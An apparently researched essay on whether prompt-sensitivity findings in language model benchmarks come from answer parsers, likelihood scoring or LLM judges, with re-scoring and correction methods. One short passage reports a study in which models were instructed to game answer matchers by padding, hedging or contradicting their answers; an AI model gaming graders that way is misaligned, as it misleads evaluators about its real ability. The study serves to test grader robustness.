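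The option labels may have caused some of Gemma 2's failures on ARC. If a prompt numbers the options but the scoring program compares the probabilities of A to D, a model would score close to chance. Hua and colleagues do not say which strings they compared, but they report that changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open models on ARC.

Whether this sensitivity is an artifact depends on how someone uses the model. The probabilities did change with the template, which is a problem for anyone who uses them directly, for instance to build a classifier. But chatbot users see the written answers, and for them the likelihood scores greatly overstated the instability.

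### Where both methods read text

The comparison is cleaner on MATH and NarrativeQA because both scorers grade generated text. MATH showed almost no prompt sensitivity even under the rule-based scorer, with an average rank correlation of 0.959, against 0.965 under the judge. The rule-based scorer extracts the final answer from its LaTeX markers, simplifies it and uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to check whether it equals the reference.

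Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that well-designed rules can be as stable as a judge. That is probably true, but the MATH templates were an easy test. They differ in headings such as "Problem" or "Task" and in their worked examples, which presumably show the model how to mark its answer. The rules might do worse with templates that produce very different kinds of reply.

Of the study's benchmarks, NarrativeQA comes closest to testing fuzzy matching. Under F1, "Fifty years" scores 0.5 when the reference is "50 years". The prompt templates include a game show, a legal deposition and a lyrical request to "whisper your reply". All of them ask for a short answer, but their style could still affect how the model phrases that answer. Replacing F1 with the judge raised the average rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 and the three commercial models. The first figure is 0.59 in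 the paper's table but 0.40 in its text, though the increase is large either way.

Part of that increase may come from the change of scale, because F1 gives partial credit and favours models that give short answers, while the judge marks answers only as right or wrong. Of the six benchmarks, only NarrativeQA shows prompt sensitivity falling when the text scorer changed and the model's method of answering did not. It is also the benchmark on which the judge agreed least with human readers.

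### What still varied when people read the answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three undergraduates mark 600 replies from one model for each benchmark. The replies covered 50 questions, each asked under 12 templates, and the majority mark counted for each reply.

| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates | Agreement between judge and people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% | 0.98 |
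| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.67 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.98 |

Cohen's κ, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

On 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma's answer was correct. People graded these answers, so a rigid matcher cannot have caused the changes, and Gemma's answers to these hard questions did depend on the template.

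Twelve templates give each question many chances to flip, though, so the 52% makes the instability between any two templates look greater than it is. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two sets of marks, across the templates. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average share of questions on which two templates give different marks is

$$D = (1-\kappa)\,2p(1-p).$$

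For GPQA, κ is 0.67, so $D$ is at most 16%, whatever the accuracy. For ARC, κ is 0.77, and with 90% of answers correct $D$ is about 4%.

These changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark average. The right-or-wrong marks also don't show when a model switches from one wrong option to another, which can happen more often on a hard benchmark. Hua and colleagues conclude that the templates had minimal impact on correctness. That conclusion is fair for average accuracy on ARC, but too strong for individual answers on GPQA.

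### How far to trust the judge

A judge that marked every reply correct would show no prompt sensitivity, so steadier scores alone don't show that a judge is marking more accurately. Its agreement with human markers is better evidence. On ARC, a κ of 0.98 at 90% accuracy corresponds to roughly two disagreements in 600 replies, too few to hide a sizeable prompt effect. On NarrativeQA, a κ of 0.67 could mean disagreement on as many as one reply in six. The human markers had a similar κ among themselves, 0.69, so the disagreement is partly due to the task itself. Hua and colleagues pooled the templates when they calculated agreement, so we can't tell whether the judge made more of its NarrativeQA errors on some templates than on others.

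They also re-scored ARC with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For most models, the two judges gave nearly identical means and standard deviations. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Gemini itself as the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.951 and its standard deviation across templates was 0.020. With GPT-4o-mini, the mean was 0.959 and the standard deviation was 0.005. Greedy decoding should have made the replies the same, so the difference probably comes from the judges. If Gemini marked the replies to just one template about seven points lower than GPT-4o-mini did, that would explain the larger standard deviation and most of the difference in means. The effect is small, but it looks like a scoring artifact from the judge.

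Other evidence supports giving the judge a reference answer, as Hua and colleagues did. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard MATH problems. They measured each method's agreement with a rule-based ground truth using Scott's π, another chance-corrected index.

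| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |

So a very small model with the answer key did better than a very large one without it. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is true. The last row also matters for the likelihood results, because ranking options by probability was almost no help in telling whether the model could write the correct answer. This version of the method is harsher than the one most benchmarks use, because the model never saw the options.

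Chandak and colleagues hand-graded four models' replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions with answers in ordinary language. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. The comparison covers only questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without their options, which excluded more than half of the original set. The study did not compare prompts, so it does not establish that matchers are equally accurate on replies to different wordings.

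Answer matchers may misjudge long or evasive replies. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) instructed models to pad their answers, to offer several answers when unsure, or to put the correct answer first and contradict it later. These tactics lowered scores with nearly all matchers, although one very small matcher gave inflated marks. Marking replies simply right or wrong was also harder to exploit than giving partial credit.

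That result is reassuring about cheating but more ambiguous about prompt sensitivity. An instruction to write at length reduced measured accuracy, and the experiment does not establish whether the models gave worse answers or the matchers were stricter with long ones.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that model-based scoring can have different error rates for different prompts, in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They ran eight small open models on a corrected version of MMLU under four kinds of prompt, and human annotators extracted the intended answers from 1,000 of the replies. The table shows each method's agreement with the annotators, again as Cohen's κ. xFinder, which Yu and colleagues trained, is a language model that reads the question, the options and the reply, and returns the chosen option.

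| Method | No format requested | Reasoning first | Fixed format requested | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.75 | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Another human annotator | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a fixed format, regular expressions are almost as good as xFinder. When the prompt asks for reasoning first, agreement falls by about 14 points for regular expressions and 9 for xFinder, but by only 2 between humans. A model-based extractor therefore reduces the scoring error that varies with the prompt, but doesn't eliminate it. First-token probabilities lose 19 points just because the prompt stops requesting a format, which again suggests that much of the variation in Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice results came from likelihood scoring.

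xFinder's errors were also systematic. Most often it assigned an option to a reply that the annotators considered invalid. In one such reply, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built a set of 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted their final answer and another set of 1,000 that endorsed several answers. The larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

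They then gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous replies that did not choose an option. With one such prompt on ARC, the larger xFinder model still picked an option in 68% of cases, and 82% of those picks were correct. Random picks would be correct about a quarter of the time, so the extractor was evidently solving the problem itself. If a prompt variant caused a model to give more replies without an answer, an extractor like this would supply many correct answers and hide a real loss of performance.

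This concern is less serious for Hua and colleagues' judge than for long reasoning and for small extractors that nobody has checked by hand. Their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is a general-purpose model and had the reference answer, so it had to compare answers, not extract them. A reference could still lead a judge to find a match in a muddled reply. But the human markers had instructions to mark ambiguous answers wrong, and the judge almost always agreed with them on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

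### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so it may be sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, take up Hua and colleagues' argument and ask how much prompt sensitivity the judge adds. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated identical prompts so they could subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency.

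Beyond that inconsistency, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It reduced agreement by about 6 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold for practical importance. None of the four tasks involved comparing a reply with a reference answer.

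*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which five judge models rated answers against a ground truth on a scale of 1 to 5, each under five wordings of the instructions. Agreement across the wordings averaged a Fleiss' κ of 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Repeating identical prompts on a sample of 100 items per model gave a κ of 0.89. Fleiss' κ counts a change from 4 to 5 as the same disagreement as a change from 1 to 5, so a simple "match or no match" decision would probably be more consistent. Even so, the judges differed too much to assume that an untested one is stable.

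Labels that require more interpretation can be even more sensitive to the prompt. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, reviews studies in which language models labelled comments by the moral values they express. On one set of comments, a model applied the label "authority" 96% more often than human coders did, but 38% less often than they did after worked examples were added to the prompt. The label "care" stayed stable under the same kinds of prompt change. Researchers who use a judge to classify open-ended opinions therefore have more to check than those who use one to decide whether "50 years" means "fifty years".

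Hua and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so this instability does not by itself undermine their comparison. Only errors that vary with the form of the reply, like those Molfese and colleagues found, could create a prompt effect. Comparisons between studies that word their judge prompts differently are more vulnerable to the instability.

### Newer models

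Nobody seems to have repeated Hua and colleagues' comparison on 2026 models. The closest work is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. It altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked for the answer letter each time. For each kind of change, it measured the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant, averaged over the benchmarks.

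Paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and the open models' scores by between 0 and 1.2 points. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. The small losses are consistent with Hua and colleagues' view that modern models tolerate rewording. But the paraphrases didn't change the requested form of the answer, so even a crude matcher was unlikely to treat the variants differently. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

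Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. A typo in a question does not usually change how the model presents its answer, so the matcher probably does not explain most of that loss. However, each figure comes from a single run and includes some random variation.

The effect of padding the prompt with characters such as spaces, quotation marks and newlines is harder to interpret. Padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.5 for Qwen 3 8B, but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. The extra characters might make a small model worse at the questions, or they might make it less likely to reply with the single letter required for scoring. Either effect would produce the same drop in accuracy, and Romanou and colleagues do not compare scoring methods. Scoring the stored replies with a second parser would help to tell the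 two effects apart.

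## What happens when only the answer parser is changed?

When Hua and colleagues changed the scoring method, the way the model answered also changed on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Re-scoring is a narrower test, in which the evaluator scores the stored replies from the original run with a second parser and compares the prompt effect under the two parsers. The text $M(v(x_i))$ in the accuracy formula stays the same and only $g$ differs, so any change in the prompt effect must come from the parser.

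Running the model again with a new parser doesn't isolate the parser's effect, because the replies change too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. When they repeated one model's run, its accuracy went from 29% to 25%. They also ran a second model, Nemotron, in two set-ups with different parsers, each time planting a wrong answer earlier in the conversation as a hint. Nemotron gave the planted answer in 21 of 100 searches in one set-up and 0 of 25 in the other. But the set-ups also used different questions and length limits, and the model reasoned before answering in only one of them, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap the parser caused.

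Re-scoring can show that a result depends on the parser, but someone has to read the replies to find out which parser is right.

### Effects that vanish or change sign

The clearest case is a side experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, with a small model and synthetic questions. A strict parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct without a hint and 0 of 400 with a wrong hint, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. Every reply marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a short source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the parser treated as part of the answer. When Pagadala and colleagues deleted the marker from the stored replies and reran the same parser, it marked all 800 correct.

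In the notation used earlier, $q$ was 1 in both conditions, while $s$ was 0.385 without the hint and 0 with it. The hint had a real effect on how often the model added the marker, but no effect on the answers, which the experiment was meant to measure.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on 125 questions, with relevant facts from a database in the prompt. A strict prompt required the models to use only those facts and to begin the reply with "Answer:". A permissive prompt also allowed them to use their own knowledge and specified no format. The parser looked for the "Answer:" line first and used a rule for free text if it found none.

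With the fallback on, the permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict prompt in word-overlap F1 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.075). With the fallback off, it scored 0.039 lower on the same stored replies (0.007 to 0.079). Both differences are statistically significant. The fallback recovered answers from 76 replies, all to permissive prompts, which raised the permissive average by 0.085 and left the strict average unchanged.

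Canedo also split the questions by how well each model could answer them without any facts. A positive figure means the permissive prompt did better.

| Questions | With the fallback | Without the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.045 | −0.039 |
| Model could not answer unaided | −0.012 | −0.090 |
| Model could partly answer unaided | +0.042 | −0.034 |
| Model could mostly answer unaided | +0.127 | +0.024 |

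The middle column suggests that the strict prompt lowers accuracy only when the model has knowledge of its own to suppress. In the right-hand column, the rows keep the same order, but the only significant subgroup result is now an advantage for the strict prompt where the model had no such knowledge.

Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure the difference between these prompts. That is fair, though the two estimates are not equally bad. Each prompt had 750 replies, so a gain of 0.085 in average F1 means a total gain of about 64, spread over at most 76 rescued replies. The rescued replies therefore gained more than 0.8 on average, and most of them must have contained something very close to the reference answer. Counting them as failures penalises the permissive prompt for a format it never requested. The free-text rule may also be too generous, since a passage of prose gives it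 more places to find a match. The strict prompt also changed both the permitted knowledge and the format, so even a perfect parser could not isolate the effect of restricting the model to the facts.

The study's other comparisons serve as a control. Where both prompts led to the same form of reply, or the prompt didn't change at all, switching off the fallback made almost no difference. With or without it, the effect of the strict wording with no facts in the prompt was 0.264, and the spread across seven ways of formatting the facts was 0.093. Across all replies, the fallback raised the average score by only 0.003, so it would have looked harmless to anyone who checked only that average.

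### How much did worked examples hurt?

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) report a case where part of the effect remains. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology), with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. They computed F1 for each topic from the articles assigned to it, then averaged the four scores.

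For Llama 3.3 70B, they give results under two parsers. The drops and the last column follow from their figures.

| Examples | Unreadable, first parser | F1, first parser | F1, second parser | Drop from zero examples, first | Drop from zero examples, second | Share of drop that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 41% |
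| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 37% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 77% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 55% |

Switching to the second parser removes about three quarters of the apparent harm with five examples and a little over a third with two. It also changes which number of examples looks worst, from five to two. The model's F1, averaged over all six prompts, rises from 0.46 to 0.76, which moves it from last to third among the five models.

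Dwivedi and Soni put the artifact at 0.53, the gap between the two parsers' scores at five examples. This is the error in the five-example score, but the parsers already differed by 0.11 with no examples, so the error in the measured effect of adding five examples is 0.42.

Unreadable replies are enough to explain nearly all of the gap between the parsers. Suppose the first parser reads a random share $r$ of the replies, and a share $a$ of all replies are correct. For a typical topic, precision is then $a$ and recall is $ra$, which gives

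$$\mathrm{F1} \approx \frac{2\,a\cdot ra}{a+ra} = \frac{2r}{1+r}\,a.$$

If $a$ is set to the second parser's F1, the formula predicts each of the first parser's six scores to within 0.05. At two examples, for instance, it predicts 0.35, and the reported score is 0.37. So the first parser seems to have failed mainly by finding no answer, and the replies it missed were about as accurate as the ones it parsed.

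A large difference between wordings in the share of unreadable replies is a warning even when no second parser is available. In their study of judge models, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's agreement with itself fell 16 points further when they reworded a question about relevance than when they repeated it unchanged. But 33% of its replies were malformed under one wording and 12% under the other, so they did not count the result as sensitivity to wording.

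### Did both parsers read the same replies?

The figures in Dwivedi and Soni's table are internally consistent, but their explanation of the figures conflicts with the code they print for the two parsers. The first parser converts the reply to lower case and checks whether it contains any of the four topic names. They quote an example of the replies it failed on, which describes the article and ends "I would classify this as: **World**." They blame the colon and the formatting around the word, which would defeat an exact match. But the printed code searches for a substring, so it would find "world" and return the right topic.

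The two printed parsers also cannot have produced the table from one set of replies. For World, Sports and Business, the first parser finds a topic in any reply where the second, which uses a regular expression, does. The second parser's only advantage is accepting variants such as "Science & Technology". With five examples, the first parser failed on 152 replies and the second on 4, so at least 148 replies would have had to use such a variant. Only 51 of the 200 articles belong to that topic, so at least 97 replies would have been wrong, and an F1 of 0.785 would have been impossible.

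A stricter parser than the printed one may have produced the first set of scores, or the two sets may have come from separate runs. Dwivedi and Soni collected this model's replies over several days because of rate limits, and they do not state that they ran both parsers on the same stored text. The size of the artifact is therefore less certain than the table suggests, although an exact-match parser would produce this pattern as replies got longer.

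Dwivedi and Soni also capped replies at 20 tokens. The reply they quote has 20 words, with the topic, "World", at the end, and its punctuation takes up tokens too. The cap would therefore have cut the reply off before it named a topic, and no parser could have recovered one. The quoted reply must be an illustration or come from a run with a higher limit.

Truncation could also account for some of the drop that remains under the second parser. It could explain the 2% of replies that stayed unreadable at five and eight examples, and it could produce wrong labels. If a reply is cut off after "This article discusses the world oil market", the second parser records World. Dwivedi and Soni take the small number of unreadable replies as confirmation that the remaining drop is real, but it shows only that the parser found a topic word in almost every reply.

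Some of the remaining drop is probably real. It is 0.12 with five examples, and the confidence intervals for zero and five examples do not overlap. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples lead the model to deliberate when it should simply answer. A simpler possibility is that the model favours the topics it has just seen, since one, two or three examples cannot cover all four. Consistent with this, the score recovers at five and eight examples, which are enough to cover every topic.

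The study's largest gain needs the same scrutiny. The F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.865 with one. Dwivedi and Soni attribute this to the model learning the reply format from the example. If the replies without examples were long and cut off at 20 tokens, the model may already have been able to identify the topics, but re-scoring could not show this because the stored text stops too soon.

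Whether two parsers read the same text also matters in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), which had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision each model stated in its reply with the action it then took. One parser searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and used the last match. The other read a line beginning "DECISION:". The table gives the share of readable decisions that differed from the action.

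| Model | Disagreement, free text | Readable | Disagreement, explicit line | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (20.7 to 33.1) | 51% | 0.7% (0.4 to 1.2) | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0 to 26.6) | 76% | 1.8% (0.9 to 3.5) | 100% |

This is an apparent gap between saying and doing rather than a prompt effect, but replies that mention several options cause the same kind of parsing error. Wang concludes that the large figures are mostly an artifact of parsing.

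For Haiku, the prompt and the sample probably changed along with the parser. We can infer this from the confidence intervals, because an interval for a proportion narrows as the sample grows, so its width can be used to estimate roughly how many decisions it is based on. Haiku's free-text interval fits about 190 readable decisions, and its explicit-line interval fits about 1,900. But the Haiku player with the step-by-step prompt made only 387 decisions in the main experiment. The larger number matches a separate run in which all four players had a more detailed prompt that required labelled lines for the odds, the rule and the decision. In that run, 1,928 of 2,032 replies were readable.

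For Flash-Lite the samples are closer in size. The explicit-line interval is consistent with the 441 decisions of the player with the step-by-step prompt. The free-text interval is consistent with about 350 readable decisions, or about 460 in total if 76% were readable, so the two sets still don't quite match.

The prompt change alone could have reduced the disagreement, because a model that has just written "DECISION: call" can easily copy it when filling in its action on the next line. Wang's account is still plausible, but the fall from 26.4% to 0.7% doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the parser. Running the phrase parser over the replies with a decision line would measure that, since those replies also contain reasoning.

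### Errors that fall on one model

A parser that suits most models can still fail badly on one. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, had nine models answer survey questions as human respondents. They then wrote additional parsing rules based on the formats the models had used, and re-scored a batch of stored answers. The new rules recovered 2,179 answers that had counted as invalid. Of these, 2,119 came from Mistral Small, 31 from Grok, 20 from Claude, 9 from DeepSeek and none from the other five models.

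The parsing rules ignore case, punctuation and wrappers. They accept an option named inside a longer sentence if the sentence doesn't negate it or mention another option. For example, "My answer is strongly agree" passes. "Agree" fails if the options include both "Agree a little" and "Agree strongly", because it could mean either. Chidichimo and colleagues applied the same rules to every model, kept the raw text, and never used the human answers to choose between possible readings of a response.

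This is a difference between models, not between prompts, and the count of recovered answers doesn't show how far any of Mistral's results moved. But a study comparing how much several models react to prompt wording could still rank Mistral as unusually sensitive, or unusually stable, only because the parser doesn't suit the way it formats answers.

No parser could have recovered a rating from some of the other invalid answers. One personality item asked respondents to rate how well the phrase "Tell the truth" described them. Of Gemma's 512 responses, 478 were requests for a phrase to rate, apparently because the model treated the item as an instruction. A count of invalid answers alone would not distinguish Gemma's misunderstanding from Mistral's formatting.

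### Evidence on loose and fuzzy matching

In most of these cases the original parser was too strict. Loose parsers can also distort scores, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) documents. The prompts asked for a final line reading "The answer is" and a letter, but the scorer searched the whole reply and used the last option mentioned. It therefore recorded the wrong option when a reply gave its answer and then rejected the others. On one test, in a comparison between models rather than prompts, this error gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the scorer read only the requested line.

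In *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a small fine-tuned model classified 50 security logs by type of threat and by severity. The study scored the same outputs with a strict parser and one labelled "fuzzy". Accuracy for threat type was 0% with the strict parser and 76% with the fuzzy one, because the strict parser discarded every line that began "Threat Type:". Accuracy for severity was 58% with both, which suggests that the fuzzy parser was not giving credit indiscriminately. But the study used only one set of outputs and did not compare prompts.

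There is therefore less direct evidence that fuzzy matching creates prompt effects than that strict matching does. Canedo's free-text fallback is the closest example, but its lenient rule may well have been more accurate than the strict one. The NarrativeQA result from Hua and colleagues uses word overlap to give partial credit, not to assign a reply to the nearest option. The loan example shows that similarity matching can create a prompt effect, but not how often it does so in published work.

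This may be partly because one kind of error is easier to notice than the other. An overly strict parser leaves many replies unread or produces an accuracy of 0%, which prompts someone to investigate. A rule that always picks the nearest option, or the last one mentioned, returns a valid label every time. The researchers who got the false 29.8-point advantage believed it and wrote it up before they found the fault in their scorer.

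## How can you test whether a prompt effect in existing data is real?

An evaluator who has the raw replies can look for faults like that one, mostly without rerunning the model. Many benchmarks would benefit from this check. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their checklist for developers includes validating any automated parser.

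Before re-scoring anything, the evaluator should write down what counts as an answer. For example, if a reply argues for one option and then names another, the evaluator could count the named option as the answer or mark the reply invalid. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results under both is in effect choosing which result to report.

### Count invalid responses and parsing routes

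The easiest check is to count the invalid responses for each prompt variant separately, because a single figure for the whole dataset can hide a large difference between variants. Splitting the count by cause also helps, because a better parser could recover an oddly formatted answer but not a refusal or a truncated reply.

Many parsers try several rules in turn, so the evaluator should also count how often each rule supplied the answer. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. When a model made these choices one at a time, the parser looked for an answer inside a dedicated tag, then for the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B", and then for a lone A or B at the end, and it logged which rule had worked. If nearly all the answers under one prompt wording come from the tag, but a third of those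 under another come from the last mention, the parser's error rates for the two wordings probably differ, even if neither has any invalid responses.

A parser with only one rule can also misread answers without anyone noticing. Marks and Vollberg's parser took the last number in a chat model's reply as its rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the parser recorded a sum of money, a confidence value or an end of the scale instead. When Marks and Vollberg extracted the answers again from the stored text, they found this error in 25 of 2,400 ratings in one condition. A check for values outside the scale could have caught only 11 of them, because the other 14 were within its range of −50 to 50.

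They corrected all 25 from the raw text. But they had not kept the responses that yielded no value, so nobody can reread them. Only 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing, about 0.1% of the planned number in each case, but the loss would matter if there had been more failures.

Unreadable replies limit how precisely we can know the true rates. If a share $x$ of replies was read as choosing X and a share $u$ was unreadable, the true share of X lies between $x$, if none of the unreadable replies chose X, and $x+u$, if all of them did.

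| | Read as X | Invalid | Possible share of X | Share of X if invalids are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 58% | 5% | 58–63% | 61% |
| Wording 2 | 45% | 25% | 45–70% | 60% |

Wording 2 could have made X anything from 18 points less popular to 12 points more popular, so the data do not settle even the direction of the effect. If fewer than 13% of the responses to wording 2 were invalid, its upper limit would fall below 58%, which would settle the direction. Dropping the invalid responses makes the effect almost disappear, but this assumes that they chose X as often as the valid ones, which nobody has checked. The worst-case bounds also assume that every valid response was read correctly, and they leave out sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

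### Score the stored replies in three ways

The next step is to score the same text with a strict matcher, a lenient matcher and an independent judge, and compare the prompt effect under each. The strict matcher should count a reply as X only if it unambiguously means X. Then $f$ is near 0 and the measured share is about $sq$, which is at most the true share $q$. The lenient matcher should count any reply that might mean X. Then $s$ is near 1 and the measured share is about $q+f(1-q)$, which is at least $q$.

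For each wording, the true value therefore lies between the two results. If one wording's entire range lies above the other's, the direction of the effect does not depend on the matcher. This holds only if the rules have these properties. Partial matching in the loan example looked lenient but missed every refusal.

A language model from a different company is a sensible judge because it is less likely to share the tested model's mistakes. It should be given the question and the options, be allowed to return "no answer", and get the same instructions for every variant. It is also worth trying a second judge and a second wording of the instructions, because the choice of judge and prompt adds variation that does not shrink with more replies. Ordinary 95% intervals leave this variation out, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and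 Benchmarking*, found that they contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

Even a small scoring rule can determine whether an effect is significant. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), models carried out multi-step projects by writing a code for each step. In one condition, the prompt told the model whether the requested step was allowed. In another, software also blocked forbidden steps. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without reasoning got 84% entirely right in the first condition and 98% in the second, a significant difference.

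The main scoring rule counted a code as an action even when the model quoted it while refusing to act. Under a second rule, which ignored codes inside refusals, the difference between these two conditions was not significant for this model in any configuration. Zhang and colleagues report both results, which show that the advantage depends on whether the scoring rule counts codes quoted in refusals.

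Agreement among the scorers is encouraging but not conclusive, because they can make the same errors. Suppose two matchers each mislabel 10% of replies to a two-option question. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of replies and are both wrong on 1%. If they mislabel the same replies, they always agree but are both wrong on 10%.

Scorers can fail together in many ways. A reply cut off midway may name an option that the model was about to reject, and all three scorers may accept that option as the answer. If they mark answers right or wrong, a gap in the answer key affects all three, including the judge.

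Adding another scorer to break ties doesn't solve this. In medicine, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared two tests for respiratory infections and ran a third wherever they disagreed. The third test matched one of them in 31 cases and the other in 55. The paper does not treat these counts as showing which test was correct, because the third test has errors of its own and nobody ran it on the specimens where the first two agreed.

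### Label a sample by hand

Someone therefore has to read replies from every variant, including those on which the scorers agree. The labeller should see neither the variant nor the matcher's label, because a person who expects wording 2 to confuse the model may read replies to it less generously. Shuffling the replies from all variants together helps hide the variant, although a reply's style sometimes reveals it.

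The labeller needs the question and the options in the order the model saw them to interpret a reply such as "the second option". The labeller should record which option the reply chooses, with "none" allowed, rather than whether the reply is correct, so that gaps in the answer key don't affect the labels. A second person should label part of the sample to give a rough idea of how many replies are ambiguous even to people.

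Most replies in a simple random sample are easy to score. The evaluator can instead oversample the replies on which the matchers disagree, then reweight the results to represent the full set. Suppose the matchers agree on 900 of one variant's 1,000 replies and disagree on 100. The evaluator labels 100 of the agreements and all 100 disagreements, and finds that the original matcher misread 2 of the agreements and 60 of the disagreements. The raw error rate in the sample is 31%, which is far too high because disagreements are overrepresented. Each labelled agreement represents nine replies, so the estimated number of errors is $9\times2+60=78$, or 7.8%.

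The first group needs labels too, because the scorers can agree on a wrong answer. They did so in 2 of the 100 replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 7%, so there may be between 5 and 63 such errors among the 900 replies.

### Correct the measured rates

The labels give a confusion matrix for each variant. With only X and "not X" to distinguish, it comes down to $s$ and $f$. Suppose the evaluator labels a random 200 replies per wording, and 120 of each 200 choose X. Under wording 1, the matcher reports X for 114 of the 120 and for 4 of the other 80, so $s=0.95$ and $f=0.05$. Under wording 2 it reports X for 84 and 16, so $s=0.70$ and $f=0.20$. (If the evaluator oversampled some replies, these counts need the weights too.)

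The measured share of X is $m=sq+f(1-q)$, as before. Collecting the terms in $q$ gives

$$m = f + (s-f)\,q,$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$q = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. For the measured rates of 0.59 and 0.50 from the earlier example, it gives

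$$q_1=\frac{0.59-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.60, \qquad q_2=\frac{0.50-0.20}{0.70-0.20}=0.60.$$

The nine-point prompt effect disappears. With several options, the same step is to invert the confusion matrix, $\mathbf q_v=C_v^{-1}\mathbf m_v$. To be square, the matrix needs a column for replies that people also found to contain no answer.

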